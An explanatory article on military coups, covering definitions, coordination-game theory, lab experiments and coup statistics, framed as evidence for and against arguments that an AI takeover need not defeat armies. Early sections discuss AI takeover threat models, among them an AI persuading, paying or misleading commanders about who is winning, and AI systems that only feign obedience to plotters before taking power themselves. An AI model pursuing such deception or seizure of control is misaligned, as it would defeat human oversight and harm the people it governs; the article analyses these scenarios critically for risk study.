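# Coups d'état as evidence that seizing a state needs few forces

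## What a coup is and what it is said to show about AI

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other insiders of a state to remove its sitting executive, meaning the president, prime minister or monarch who governs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* counts more than 490 attempts since 1950, including failures. Plotters often command only a small part of the armed forces, but some succeed because the other soldiers join them or stay in barracks. Some writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) see this as a precedent. They reason that if a few hundred soldiers can take over a state, an AI system trying to take control from humanity might not have to defeat any army either.

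The July 2023 coup in Niger began with a single unit. On the morning of the 26th, according to the defence intelligence publisher Janes (2023), the Presidential Guard took control of the palace it normally protected and detained President Mohamed Bazoum and his family. Guardsmen then tried to negotiate with Bazoum, and a military source told the magazine *Jeune Afrique* that the talks were meant to avoid a clash with the rest of the army. The same day, a colonel-major announced on national television that the president was out, the country's institutions suspended and its borders closed, as DW reported in *Niger military backs call to remove President Bazoum* (2023). The army command declared its support the next day, saying that a confrontation could end in a "bloodbath", according to Reuters in *Niger's army command declares support for military coup* (2023). By 28 July, state television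 had presented General Omar Tchiani, the guard's commander, as the country's new leader, according to DW's *Niger coup bid* (2023).

That took three days, and the army never fought the guard. Soldiers defect when they actively change sides and stand aside when they neither help nor resist. Niger's generals stood aside for a day and then defected, saying they feared a fight.

### Coups and their neighbours

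Scholars mostly agree that a coup targets the state's chief executive, but they agree much less about who may carry one out. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, the political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011) compared fourteen earlier datasets. Some count only attempts by the armed forces, while others include attempts by any organised faction, even mercenaries. Powell and Thyne's own definition falls between these. It allows the plotters to be soldiers or civilians, provided they belong to the elite inside the state apparatus, and requires the attempt to be illegal and visible. It does not require any deaths, and they note that most attempts are bloodless.

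There is a practical reason to count attempts by civilians as coups. Members of a government often start a coup on their own, and the army decides later whether it will succeed. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia attempted a coup and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. A dataset limited to coups by soldiers would leave out his attempt and many other failed ones.

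The strategist Edward Luttwak defined a coup as the infiltration of "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to cut the government off from the rest (quoted in Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing*, 1999). Coups therefore start small by his definition. Powell and Thyne's definition is broader and also counts the removal of a president by the entire high command. A long list of coups under the broader definition therefore mixes cases where one battalion moved with cases where the whole army did, and only the first kind is evidence of how few soldiers a seizure needs.

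A coup differs from the events that people confuse with it in who acts and whose forces they use. The cases in the last column come from Powell and Thyne.

| Event | Who acts | Whose forces | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Insiders of the state, against the chief executive | Part of the state's own | Iran, 1953: Iranians overthrew Mosaddeq, with the CIA in support |
| Self-coup | The leader already in office | The state's own, under his command from the start | Syria, 1962: Khaled el-Azm, lawfully premier, tried to seize powers beyond the constitution |
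| Mutiny | Soldiers or police, against their officers | Their own unit | Nepal: police revolted over poor food rations and left the prime minister alone |
| Revolution or popular uprising | Large parts of the population | Crowds, at least to begin with | South Korea, 1960: student protests led in the end to President Rhee's resignation |
| Civil war | Organised rebels outside the government | An army of their own | El Salvador, 1981: the FMLN guerrillas launched a major offensive |
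| Foreign conquest | Another state | That state's army | Uganda, 1979: Tanzania's military brought down Idi Amin |

Real events do not always fit one category. The Salvadoran guerrillas also called on government soldiers to defect, which is the response coup plotters want, but Powell and Thyne exclude the episode because no part of the government helped. A recent case in Niger is also hard to classify. On 29 August 2026 young soldiers took officers hostage at a base in the capital, Niamey, and fired on what the defence minister called sensitive sites. The Associated Press used the word "mutiny" in *Dozens of soldiers killed or arrested after an apparent mutiny* (2026), while Powell and Thyne provisionally entered a coup attempt in their dataset, which they keep up to date online. The classification depends on whether the soldiers wanted to bring down Tchiani or only to defy their commanders,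 which can be hard to find out when a rising fails within a day or so.

A revolution needs popular support, whereas *The Selfie Coup* (2020), an article on the legal-commentary site Verdict, describes a coup as the work of an elite group that can do without it. The article also describes the self-coup, in which a leader who came to office more or less legally uses his position to overthrow the legal order. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their list of candidate coups because a leader cannot unseat himself. Self-coups are also weak evidence of how small a force can seize a state, since the leader may already command the whole security apparatus and need it to keep obeying him.

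### AI takeover and AI-enabled coups

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity, against its will and for their own ends. In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group seizes a state using AI systems that obey them. No one has yet seen either. Writers often discuss them together, partly because the same abilities (hacking, planning, persuasion, the control of weapons) would be useful in both.

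The history of coups bears fairly directly on an AI-enabled coup, because humans still give the orders. A general who commands a fleet of obedient drones still has a rank, old comrades in other units and perhaps a face that viewers know from television. An AI system acting for itself may have none of these, so the same history may apply less directly to an AI takeover. An AI-enabled coup becomes possible when AI systems do exactly what their controller tells them, while a takeover presupposes systems that pursue something else. Making AI perfectly obedient to its owner would therefore do a great deal to prevent a takeover but nothing to prevent a coup by the owner.

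An AI-enabled coup could turn into an AI takeover. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, raises the possibility of plotters using AI systems that only appear to obey them. The coup could succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves.

### The argument from coups

Stated in full, the argument about AI takeover runs as follows.

1. Small groups have seized states whose armed forces were many times larger than their own.
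2. They succeeded because the other forces joined them or stood aside.
3. An AI could bring about the same response in the people who control armed force.
4. Therefore an AI takeover need not involve defeating the world's armies.

The first premise can be checked, at least in principle, by counting the soldiers on each side. The claim about why small groups succeeded is harder to check, because an army that does nothing leaves little evidence of its reasons. The generals may have judged that the plotters would win, they may have disliked the president, or the unit in the palace may have been the strongest in the capital. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing power*, favours the first explanation and treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. The premise about AI is a forecast that covers several different possibilities.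 An AI might persuade commanders, pay them, or mislead them about who is winning. It might also work through a human front man, whom the soldiers would take for an ordinary plotter.

The claim that an AI takeover need not involve a war is modest, because it leaves open how likely a takeover without war is. A bolder claim from the same premises is that takeover would be *easier* than a comparison of forces suggests. The two claims need different evidence. A few well-documented coups may be enough to show that a small force can sometimes take a state. Estimating the odds also requires looking at the small forces that tried and failed, which a list of famous successes leaves out.

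### Three gaps

Even if the historical premises are true, the conclusion about AI needs further argument. Taking a government, keeping it, and extending control from one state to all of humanity are separate tasks, and coups are mainly evidence about the first. Humans also carried out every coup on record, so applying this evidence to an AI that would try something similar requires another step.

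Powell and Thyne call a coup successful if the plotters hold power for seven days. That is a reasonable rule for dating events, but holding power for a week is weak evidence of lasting control. Tchiani met this standard in 2023 without a battle. Three years later, when young soldiers mutinied in Niamey, his junta had to fight. The presidential guard secured the palace and went to retake the base at the airport, and analysts and diplomats told the Associated Press that Russia's Africa Corps supported it from the air and on the ground. Other units were moving towards the capital, and one analyst could not tell whether they were coming to help the mutineers or the junta. State television reported several hours of fighting in several places. An AI takeover is by definition lasting, so the argument needs evidence about how secure the junta was in 2026 as much as about how it took power over three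 days in 2023.

**From human plotters to AI.** Officers are well placed to plot because they have weapons within reach and command large numbers of soldiers accustomed to obeying them, according to Verdict. Some plotters are very senior. When soldiers in Guinea-Bissau announced in November 2025 that they had deposed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló, he blamed the army's own chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Soldiers in Guinea-Bissau appear on state television saying they have seized power*. An AI system that a defence ministry had installed to plan logistics would be inside the state in one sense, and might be very well informed about it. But it would hold no office, and a colonel would not think of it as a superior or a comrade. Taken literally, Powell and Thyne's definition rules out a coup by an AI acting for itself, since the AI is not a member of the state's elite. The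 definition only settles what to call such a seizure of power, and it is a separate, factual question whether soldiers' willingness to stand aside depends on who is asking them.

Coup plotters take over an organisation that already exists, with a palace to occupy, a chain of command that runs down from it, and a civil service used to working for whoever is in charge. Humanity as a whole has no such organisation. The guardsmen who seized power in Niamey gained a claim only to Niger, and governments in the region and beyond condemned them within days. Forethought suggests that very rapid AI progress might make one country so dominant that whoever seized it could go on to control the rest of the world. This step depends on a technological lead over other states rather than on foreign armies choosing to stand aside, so it needs separate evidence.

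### Who makes the argument, and who resists it

Forethought cites the precedent, noting that coups "have succeeded with just a few battalions" where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, sometimes a thousand. Forethought writes about coups by humans, and much of its case relies on a different mechanism, in which machines replace the soldiers and the plotters no longer have anyone to win over. Other writers apply the precedent to AI systems acting for themselves. They argue that an AI that could plan and deceive better than any colonel would need an army of its own less than it would need other armies to stay out of the way.

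On the opposing view, soldiers stand aside in a coup because most of them have little at stake. One set of officers replaces another, and the army keeps its pay, its ranks and its country. An AI that meant to rule over everyone could not credibly offer that, and people who learned what it was doing would have strong reasons to unite against it. Those who hold this view can also point out that mature democracies rarely see even an attempted coup. Forethought itself explains this by saying that their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If that is right, an AI that revealed itself could expect armies to resist it as they would a foreign invader, and it would have to fight them.

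## Theory and laboratory games: why soldiers back the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that officers try to work out who will win a coup because backing the loser can end a career or a life. This contrasts with the view that soldiers stand aside because a coup changes little for them. If Singh is right, a small force can take a state by looking like the winner, and soldiers may go along with a challenger whose cause they dislike.

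### Battle, election or coordination game

In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), the historian Orbach summarises two older accounts of what decides a coup, both of which Singh rejects. One treats a coup as a battle, won by the stronger or more skilful force. Singh attributes this view to Edward Luttwak, whose handbook for coups stresses speed, secrecy and good intelligence. The other treats a coup as an election among officers, won by the side that persuades more of them that it deserves to govern. A historian of Nazi Germany once told Orbach that the attempt to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944 was "the last ballot in Nazi Germany", with the generals as the only voters.

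Singh's own account treats a coup as a coordination game. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, he uses a textbook version called the battle of the sexes, in which two people would rather spend the evening together than apart, but each prefers a different outing. Two colonels could face the same problem if one likes the president and the other likes the challenger, but both would hate to end up shooting at each other. Without either man changing his preference, both stay loyal if each expects the other to, and both join the coup if each expects the other to join.

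Singh argues against the battle account that both sides in a coup belong to the same country and want to rule it without destroying it. They therefore avoid using all their force, and they usually surrender or flee when they are losing. This fits the low death toll of most coups, but a defender of the battle account could reply that the weaker side in an ordinary war also gives up when it sees that it will lose. Cases in which the stronger side lost are better evidence. Singh's main example is the Soviet coup of August 1991, which failed even though its leaders had far more force than Boris Yeltsin.

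His evidence against the election account comes largely from Ghana, where he interviewed officers who had been on either side of several coups. Most told him that their politics had little to do with their decision, and that self-interest and responsibility for their men pushed them towards the side more likely to win. Their testimony is valuable, but they gave it after the fact and may have had reasons to play down their politics.

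Beth Rabinowitz, the political scientist who wrote the Strategy Bridge review, suggests that plotters may manage to look like winners only because much of the army already thinks the government illegitimate, and that it may be hard to convince people by radio that a popular government is finished. An officer could then truthfully say that he followed the likely winner, even though that side was likely to win because of his colleagues' political opinions. In such a case the election and coordination accounts are hard to tell apart, and interviews with individual officers would not distinguish them.

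The battle label is also a little unfair to Luttwak. In a later preface to *Coup d'état*, he calls the coup a form of politics that needs guns "as an aid to persuasion". He defines a coup as plotters turning one part of the state's machinery against the rest, and he regards one that becomes a civil war as a failure. Luttwak and Singh agree that most of the army will not fight, but they disagree about why. Luttwak thinks most of it is too slow or too cut off to intervene before the coup is over, while Singh thinks it may have every opportunity to intervene but each commander is waiting to see what the others do.

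### The tipping belief

A small calculation illustrates how much a commander's preferences can matter when he is afraid of backing the loser. The numbers are invented, since nobody has measured these quantities in a real army.

Suppose a commander must back either the incumbent or the challenger. He gains *c* if he backs a challenger who wins, and *i* if he backs an incumbent who wins. If he backs the losing side, he loses *L*. Let *p* be the probability he assigns to the challenger winning.

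Backing the challenger is worth *pc* − (1 − *p*)*L* to him on average, because he gains *c* with probability *p* and loses *L* otherwise. Backing the incumbent is worth (1 − *p*)*i* − *pL*. He therefore does better with the challenger when

*pc* − (1 − *p*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*i* − *pL*

and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > (*i* + *L*) / (*c* + *i* + 2*L*).

The right-hand side is his tipping belief. Take a commander who prefers the incumbent, with *c* = 1 and *i* = 3, and who would lose 10 by picking the wrong side. His tipping belief is 13/24, or about 54 per cent. Without that penalty, he would need to be 75 per cent sure the challenger would win before changing sides.

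The tipping belief differs from one half by (*i* − *c*) / 2(*c* + *i* + 2*L*). The numerator, *i* − *c*, is the commander's preference between the two sides. The penalty for losing, *L*, appears only in the denominator, so a larger *L* shrinks the effect of the preference but never reverses it. The table compares this commander with a colleague who has the opposite preference.

| Cost of backing the loser (*L*) | Prefers the incumbent (*c* = 1, *i* = 3) | Prefers the challenger (*c* = 3, *i* = 1) |
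|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 54% | 46% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 49.5% |

When the penalty for losing is 10, the two men act differently only if they put the challenger's chances between 46 and 54 per cent. Outside that range, they make the same choice despite their political disagreement. This example illustrates Singh's point and shows how an unpopular challenger could win.

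But this depends on the commander's preference being small compared with the penalty for losing. If he valued the government's survival at 30 instead of 3, with everything else unchanged, he would stay with the government until he thought the challenger had a 78 per cent chance of winning. Strong loyalty to a constitution could have this effect.

The formula also omits the option of doing nothing, which real officers have. Suppose the commander neither gains nor loses by standing aside. The man with *c* = 1, *i* = 3 and *L* = 10 now joins the challenger only if *p* exceeds *L* / (*c* + *L*), which is 10/11 or 91 per cent. He fights for the incumbent only if *p* is below *i* / (*i* + *L*), which is 3/13 or 23 per cent. Between those figures he stays in barracks. That helps plotters who already hold the palace, because the incumbent needs somebody to retake it.

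Winners may punish those who stand aside. If this commander lost 4 by standing aside, whoever won, the range in which he did so would shrink to between 53.8 and 54.5 per cent, and he would in effect be choosing a side again. In the model in Capozza's *When Coups Win* (2026), winners purge losers, so undecided officers move early instead of waiting. A reputation for savagery helps a junta in this model, but only up to a point, because officers will not join a junta they fear too much.

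### Making a fact

If officers act on what they expect, a challenger can gain by changing their expectations, which Singh calls "making a fact". According to a review of the book in Australian Outlook, the challenger bluffs senior officers into believing that most of the army has already gone over to him, and those who believe him then make it true. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh said that a competent coup-maker publicly claims that everybody in the military supports him, so any resistance would be minor and futile. According to Singh, an officer's primary concern at that moment is to avoid a civil war, and an officer who believes the announcement will expect resistance to cause one.

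In the example above, a commander who gives the challenger a 40 per cent chance stays loyal. If an announcement raises his estimate to 60 per cent, he changes sides, although he likes the challenger no better than before. If *L* were 0, he would need an estimate of 75 per cent to change sides, so the same announcement would not move him. Making a fact therefore works best when people are frightened and have to choose a side.

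A commander may suspect that the challenger is lying about his support and still go along, if he thinks his fellow commanders believe the announcement. They may be reasoning about him in the same way. This makes common knowledge important, meaning something that everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Suppose the challenger telephones ten commanders one after another and tells each that the coup has won. Each has heard the claim, but none can be sure that the other nine have heard it, or that they heard the same version. If all ten hear it in one broadcast, each also knows that the others heard it. In a coordination game, a commander needs that information most, even if the broadcast contains no more information about the challenger's strength than the calls did.

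A meeting of senior officers can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Everyone present hears the claim and sees that nobody objects. The officers learn something from that silence, even if half of them are silent only because the others are. Generals are also better placed than captains to create this effect. According to Singh, as reported by Orbach, coups from the top of an army succeed more often because the army's leaders can use their connections and influence to control what other officers hear.

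Broadcasting may have lost some of this power. In a later preface, Luttwak dismisses the idea that plotters can still gain much by seizing "the radio station", because even a very small country may have a dozen of them and social media has made all broadcasting less important. Challengers also have a problem when officers follow different channels. Each officer may hear the announcement without being confident that the others heard it, or may hear the government deny it a minute later, as in effect happened in Turkey in 2016. Orbach concludes that each side must now show that it has already won while its rival can still speak.

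### When each officer has his own information

The two colonels in Singh's game are uncertain only about each other. Real officers are also unsure how strong the government is, and each has his own hints, perhaps the mood of his battalion or a call from a friend in the capital. Economists call a coordination game with this kind of private information a global game. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the idea in 1993, and the overthrow of a regime has since become its standard application, according to *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026).

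In Baker and colleagues' version, θ is the share of potential participants that a coup needs to succeed. If θ is 0 or less, the regime falls whatever anyone does. If it is above 1, the regime survives even if everyone joins. In between, the coup succeeds if enough people join. If everyone could see θ, then for any value between 0 and 1 there would be two stable outcomes, one in which everyone joins and one in which no one does, and theory could not predict which would occur.

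Private information removes this ambiguity. Suppose that each person has a slightly inaccurate reading of θ. Someone with a very low reading is confident that the regime will fall, so he joins whatever he expects others to do. Someone with a very high reading stays out. A person whose reading is a little above the very low ones can count on the people below him to join, so he joins too, and the same reasoning applies to the next person up. Similar reasoning works downwards from the very high readings. When the readings are accurate enough, the two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, below which everyone joins and above which everyone stays out.

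A short calculation finds the cutoff when readings are very accurate. The person exactly at the cutoff has no idea whether most others have readings above or below his own. For him, any share of joiners between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the chance that at least θ of them join is 1 − θ. Let him gain *b* from joining a coup that succeeds and lose *k* from joining one that fails. He is indifferent when (1 − θ)*b* = θ*k*, which gives

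θ = *b* / (*b* + *k*).

If the gain equals the loss, coups succeed against every regime that would fall to half the potential participants. If the loss is ten times the gain (*b* = 1, *k* = 10), the cutoff is 1/11, and coups succeed only against regimes that would fall to 9 per cent of them. A person at the cutoff must be 91 per cent sure of success, the same figure as for the commander who could stand aside, because people in this game can stand aside too.

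Fear of losing therefore has opposite effects in the two models. When commanders must pick a side, it makes their loyalties nearly irrelevant, and the government's survival depends on who they expect to win. When they can safely stay out, it discourages them from joining the plotters, which protects the government, at least if the plotters need active help. Much then depends on whether the plotters can win while the rest of the army stays out. The guardsmen in Niger already held the president in July 2023, so they could wait while the other generals made up their minds, which plotters who still had to take a defended palace could not have done.

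Officers can all learn the same thing from one event, such as an earlier coup attempt that the regime survived. In the model in Little's *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (2017), officers join a coup only if others do, and they all know that a regime with such a record is relatively strong. Each may then hold back because he expects the rest to, however unhappy they have all become. Rabinowitz doubts a similar claim by Singh about the effect of past coups, arguing that officers can easily blame old failures on the plotters' incompetence.

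Street protests may be another such event. Casper and Tyson (2014) modelled a protest as a public signal. The turnout pools what many citizens know about a ruler, and because every officer can see it, it helps officers coordinate a coup. A crowd could therefore help bring down a government without confronting any soldiers. This need not contradict Singh, who concludes that civilians hardly matter once a coup has begun but makes an exception for those who can influence officers.

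Baker and colleagues also fitted their model to real coups, using a dataset from the Cline Center at the University of Illinois that runs from 1950 to 2021. They had no figures for how many people joined each attempt, so they relied on labels in the data. They classed attempts labelled conspiratorial as weak, assuming that fewer than 10 per cent of potential participants had joined, and those labelled popular as strong, assuming that more than 90 per cent had. All 198 weak attempts failed, while 71 of the 82 strong ones succeeded. Of the 559 that were neither, 305 succeeded.

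This is weaker evidence against the idea that a coup needs few people than it first appears. If the coders tended to write "conspiracy" when a government had uncovered a plot early, weak coups fail almost by definition. The categories also describe how much support an attempt attracted, not how many soldiers began it, so a coup that one battalion started and the whole army then joined would not count as weak.

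Baker and colleagues use the same exercise to estimate how much people know about the government's strength before they choose. On a scale where regimes' strength typically varies by 1, the typical error in a person's private reading is 1.02 in the simplest version and around 1.75 once they add information about each country. Potential participants therefore misjudge a regime's strength by more than regimes usually differ. This estimate is rough because it also depends on the labels. If it is anywhere near right, an officer has little to go on except the behavior of other officers.

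What a bluff can do also depends on how much officers know on their own. Economists call a signal that everyone sees but that carries no information about the facts a "sunspot". *Sunspots in Global Games* explains that theory predicts a sunspot can influence which outcome players reach when a game has several stable outcomes, but not when private information leaves only one. By that logic, an empty announcement should fail with officers who already have a good idea of the government's strength. However, few coup announcements are entirely empty, since getting on air at all is evidence of some strength.

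In Capozza's model, an officer's weight depends on his arms, his command and how close he is to the events, and numbers alone add nothing. The standard game counts every participant equally. His plotters also choose when to act, and they move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate of coups mainly reflects how much risk plotters will accept. If he is right, a success rate near one half doesn't measure the odds for a small force picked at random, because most forces with poor prospects never try.

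### Students in the laboratory

Economists can't run experiments on coups, but they have run them on games with a similar structure. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels compared groups whose members all had the same information with groups whose members each had their own private information. Their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes the design in detail. The games were meant to represent currency crises, in which speculators succeed only if enough of them sell, but the instructions did not mention attacks.

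The experiment used 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in 25 sessions of fifteen people who could not communicate. Each student chose repeatedly between option A, which paid a safe sum, and option B, which paid *Y* points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. *Y* varied at random between 10 and 90. A higher *Y* meant that option B paid more and needed fewer students to succeed, rather like a weaker regime. In most sessions, success required all fifteen students at *Y* = 20, eight at *Y* = 50, and only one at *Y* = 76. Everyone saw *Y* in 13 sessions. In the other 12, each student saw only a private estimate of *Y*, which could be wrong by up to 10 points either way.

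Students quickly settled on cutoffs, choosing A when the number on their screen was low and B when it was high. Among students new to the experiment, 92 per cent of strategies fitted a sensible cutoff. For the sessions with those hurdles, the table compares the average value of *Y* above which B succeeded with the value global-game theory predicts when hints are private.

| Safe payoff from A | Everyone sees *Y* | Private hints | Theory, private hints |
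|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40.5 | 44.2 | 41.8 |
| 50 | 52.8 | 54.7 | 66.0 |

The theory predicted behaviour well when the safe payoff was 20 but badly when it was 50, where students were much bolder than it predicted. A student who gives up a sure 50 points for a chance of 52.8 needs to be about 95 per cent certain that enough others will do the same. The students were strangers and could not communicate, yet they reached that level of confidence in one another and were mostly right.

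After allowing for other differences between sessions, Heinemann and colleagues found that the cutoff was 2.45 points lower when everybody saw *Y*, which made a successful joint move about 3 percentage points more likely. This modestly supports the idea that common knowledge makes joint action easier. But the private hints were honest and fairly accurate, so even the students without shared information knew roughly what *Y* was. Officers on the morning of a coup may know much less, and a public announcement could then make a larger difference.

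The students could also learn from practice, because they made 160 decisions each and saw after every round how many others had chosen B, whereas an officer may face this choice once in his career. In Frankfurt, a student who gave up the safe 20 points and got nothing lost about five euro cents. No student had to consider superiors, comrades or a government he believed in. The experimenters always told the truth about *Y* within the stated margin, so nobody could mislead the others about who was winning, which Singh thinks is decisive in a coup.

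Helland, Iachan and colleagues, in *Information quality and regime change*, later used a very similar game to test the effect of vaguer information. They put 160 students in Norway into groups of ten. In half the groups the hints could be off by 10 points, and in the other half by 20. Theory predicted that vaguer hints would make students bolder in this game, lowering the cutoff from 41.4 to 37.8, but the students became more cautious. Helland and colleagues can explain this if people think only a step or two ahead about what others will do, whereas the theory assumes that they carry on this reasoning without limit. They also report that another economist, Kneeland, found that such limited reasoning fitted the data of Heinemann and colleagues better than the full theory did.

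If officers resemble these students at all, confusion alone tends to favour the incumbent, because people who are unsure of each other stay with the safe option. This holds only while doing nothing is safe. An officer who believes the winners will punish anyone who stayed out has no safe option, and the experiments did not include that situation.

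## Statistics: how often coups succeed, who succeeds and where

About half of all recorded coup attempts succeed. Powell and Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, 227 of which succeeded (49.7 per cent). By 2023 their updated list had 491 attempts and 245 successes (49.9 per cent). Many coup leaders already commanded much of the government's army, and presumably few of them would have acted if they had expected to lose. This may help explain why attacks on governments with armies succeed so often.

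### What the datasets count

Powell and Thyne built their list from the fourteen earlier ones. After merging matching entries, they checked 1,259 alleged coups against newspapers and other records and rejected more than 800. In 171 cases they found no evidence that anything had happened. Another 167, mostly plots and rumours, involved no open move against the government, and 153 were fighting by rebels. They leave out plots partly because governments invent them to justify repression. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and it is unclear whether the officers would have acted.

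Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, a rule many scholars have used since the 1970s. Under this rule, the Soviet plotters of August 1991 failed, although they removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary. The main alternative is to ask whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, but this requires knowing what they wanted, and nearly all plotters claim to be acting for democracy. The leaders of the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, held elections afterward and barred soldiers from standing. The seven-day rule counts their coup as a success without requiring researchers to guess their motives.

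Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, require ten days, because foreign governments' reactions in the first days can also affect the outcome. They compare their own dataset with several others, including the one Monty and Donna Marshall compiled for the Center for Systemic Peace. The success rates below are calculated from the totals they give.

| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
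|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Cline Center (military coups only) | 1946–2005 | 511 | 227 | 44% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |

The two totals at the top are nearly equal, but they include some different events. Albrecht and colleagues dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and added 37 others. They count only coups by officers of the regular armed forces, which excludes attempts led by civilians, and they removed several events that they consider mutinies.

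The largest current list is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*. Version 2.2.2 covers 1945 to early 2026 and contains 1,161 events, of which 472 were realized coups, 408 were failed attempts and 281 were conspiracies. The success rate is 54 per cent without the conspiracies and 41 per cent with them. Whether conspiracies count as attempts therefore affects the rate more than most disagreements over individual cases do.

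The Cline Center's list has also grown quickly. According to its version history, the two most recent rounds of additions brought in 161 events, 66 of which Powell and Thyne had considered and discarded. Unlike Powell and Thyne, the center includes self-coups. It classifies an event dated 6 January 2021, when a crowd stormed the US Capitol, as both a self-coup and a coup by dissidents. The center released version 2.2.2 only to correct an event it had wrongly labelled a conspiracy. The event's code matches the takeover in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025.

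Powell and Thyne's totals will change too. When they provisionally added the August 2026 attempt in Niger, they announced that "substantial revisions" would follow within weeks.

Any list of coups built from news reports probably misses some failed attempts. A successful coup makes headlines everywhere, but an attempt that loyal troops put down within an hour may not, especially in a country with few foreign correspondents. Powell and Thyne checked for this bias by looking at the events they could not verify. These were somewhat more common in the regions that Western media cover least, but the difference was not statistically significant. If small failures are still missing, the true success rate is lower than the recorded one.

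### Rank and position

Coups led from the top of an army succeed much more often than coups led from below. Hale's *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* (2018) reports Singh's success rates by rank. Albrecht and colleagues instead classify plotters as "elite officers" if they already belong to the political leadership, for example as defence minister, chief of staff or member of a ruling junta, and as "combat officers" otherwise.

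| Who led the attempt | Success rate | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Generals | Almost 70% | Singh |
| Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels | Just over 40% | Singh |
| Junior officers, sergeants and enlisted men | Under 30% | Singh |
| Elite officers | 76.4% (146 of 191) | Albrecht and colleagues |
| Combat officers | 29.0% (83 of 286) | Albrecht and colleagues |

The two coups that Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led in Egypt show the difference between the two classifications. In 1952 he overthrew the monarchy as an outsider, so Albrecht and colleagues class this as a combat officer coup, even though a general, Naguib, took part. Two years later Nasser pushed Naguib aside. He was still a colonel but now sat on the ruling junta, so they class the second coup as an elite one.

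Both sets of figures are raw percentages that don't account for differences between the countries or periods in which generals and captains tend to attempt coups. Albrecht and colleagues control for regime type, the leader's time in office, national income, the Cold War and other factors, but only in models of whether a dictatorship gives way to a democracy or to another dictatorship after a coup. Those models don't estimate how much rank affects a coup's chance of success. Singh tested coup outcomes against economic, political and military variables, and in his regressions coups from the lower ranks were strongly associated with failure.

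At least three things could explain the advantage of high rank. Singh argues that generals can shape what other officers expect. Hale's simpler explanation is that when the whole high command backs a coup, the officers below just carry out their orders as usual. A general may also be better able to wait for a good moment, while a captain who hears he is about to be arrested has to act at once.

Hale thinks that Turkey's armed forces are so large and so spread out that a coup there can hardly succeed without the top commanders. In September 1980 the chief of the general staff and the other military chiefs took power without opposition inside the armed forces. In February 1962 Colonel Talat Aydemir had the support of crucial units in the capital and at one point seemed about to take the presidential complex, but the chief of staff and most of the armed forces opposed him, and he backed down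 to avoid a civil war. The coup of May 1960 also began among middle-ranking officers and succeeded against the will of the chief of staff, but the officers had recruited four generals before they acted.

In Albrecht and colleagues' data, elite officers led 146 of the 229 successful coups, or 64 per cent, so the overall success rate is limited evidence of what small forces can do. A chief of staff may send only a few hundred soldiers to the palace, but his strength is much greater than that, because hundreds of thousands more are used to obeying him. The 83 successful coups by combat officers are better evidence that a small group can bring an army over to its side, because those plotters had to win over or neutralise people they did not command.

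These datasets don't record the size of the force. Powell and Thyne's list gives the country and date of each attempt and whether it succeeded. The Cline Center adds details such as the type of actor and the fate of the deposed leader. Albrecht and colleagues planned to add information on the resources that plotters used, which would come closer to measuring the force. For now, a researcher can calculate how often coups led by colonels succeed, but not how often coups carried out by a battalion do. The second figure matters at least as much to the AI argument. An AI system with no rank would also not fit into either of Albrecht and colleagues' groups.

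### Why half is not the odds for a random battalion

The 491 coup attempts since 1950 took place in at most about 4 per cent of the more than 12,000 country-years in that period (a country-year is one country observed for one year). Nobody attempted a coup in the rest, although most of those countries had soldiers stationed within reach of the capital.

The most likely reason is that plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk, as Capozza's model assumes. If a plotter would lose as much by failing as he would gain by winning, he needs a chance of success above 50 per cent. If failure means execution and he values his life three times as much as the presidency, he needs a chance above 75 per cent.

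A hypothetical example with 1,000 equal-sized battalions in different countries shows how this affects the record. Some are in capitals where the president is hated and the other commanders are wavering, but most are not. Only the battalions with an even chance of success attempt a coup.

| Situation | Battalions | Chance of success | Do they try? | Recorded successes | Successes if all tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
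| Favourable | 40 | 50% | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| Poor | 160 | 10% | No | 0 | 16 |
| Hopeless | 800 | 2% | No | 0 | 16 |

A historian would find 20 successes in 40 attempts, a rate of 50 per cent. But a battalion picked at random would have only about a 5 per cent chance of success (52 in 1,000). All the battalions are the same size, so the difference comes entirely from their situations.

The same record is also consistent with a much less secure world. If the 960 battalions that stayed in barracks each had a 40 per cent chance of success, the historian would still find 20 successes in 40 attempts, but a random battalion's chance would be just over 40 per cent. The success rate among attempts is the same in both worlds, so deciding between them requires evidence about the cases where nobody moved.

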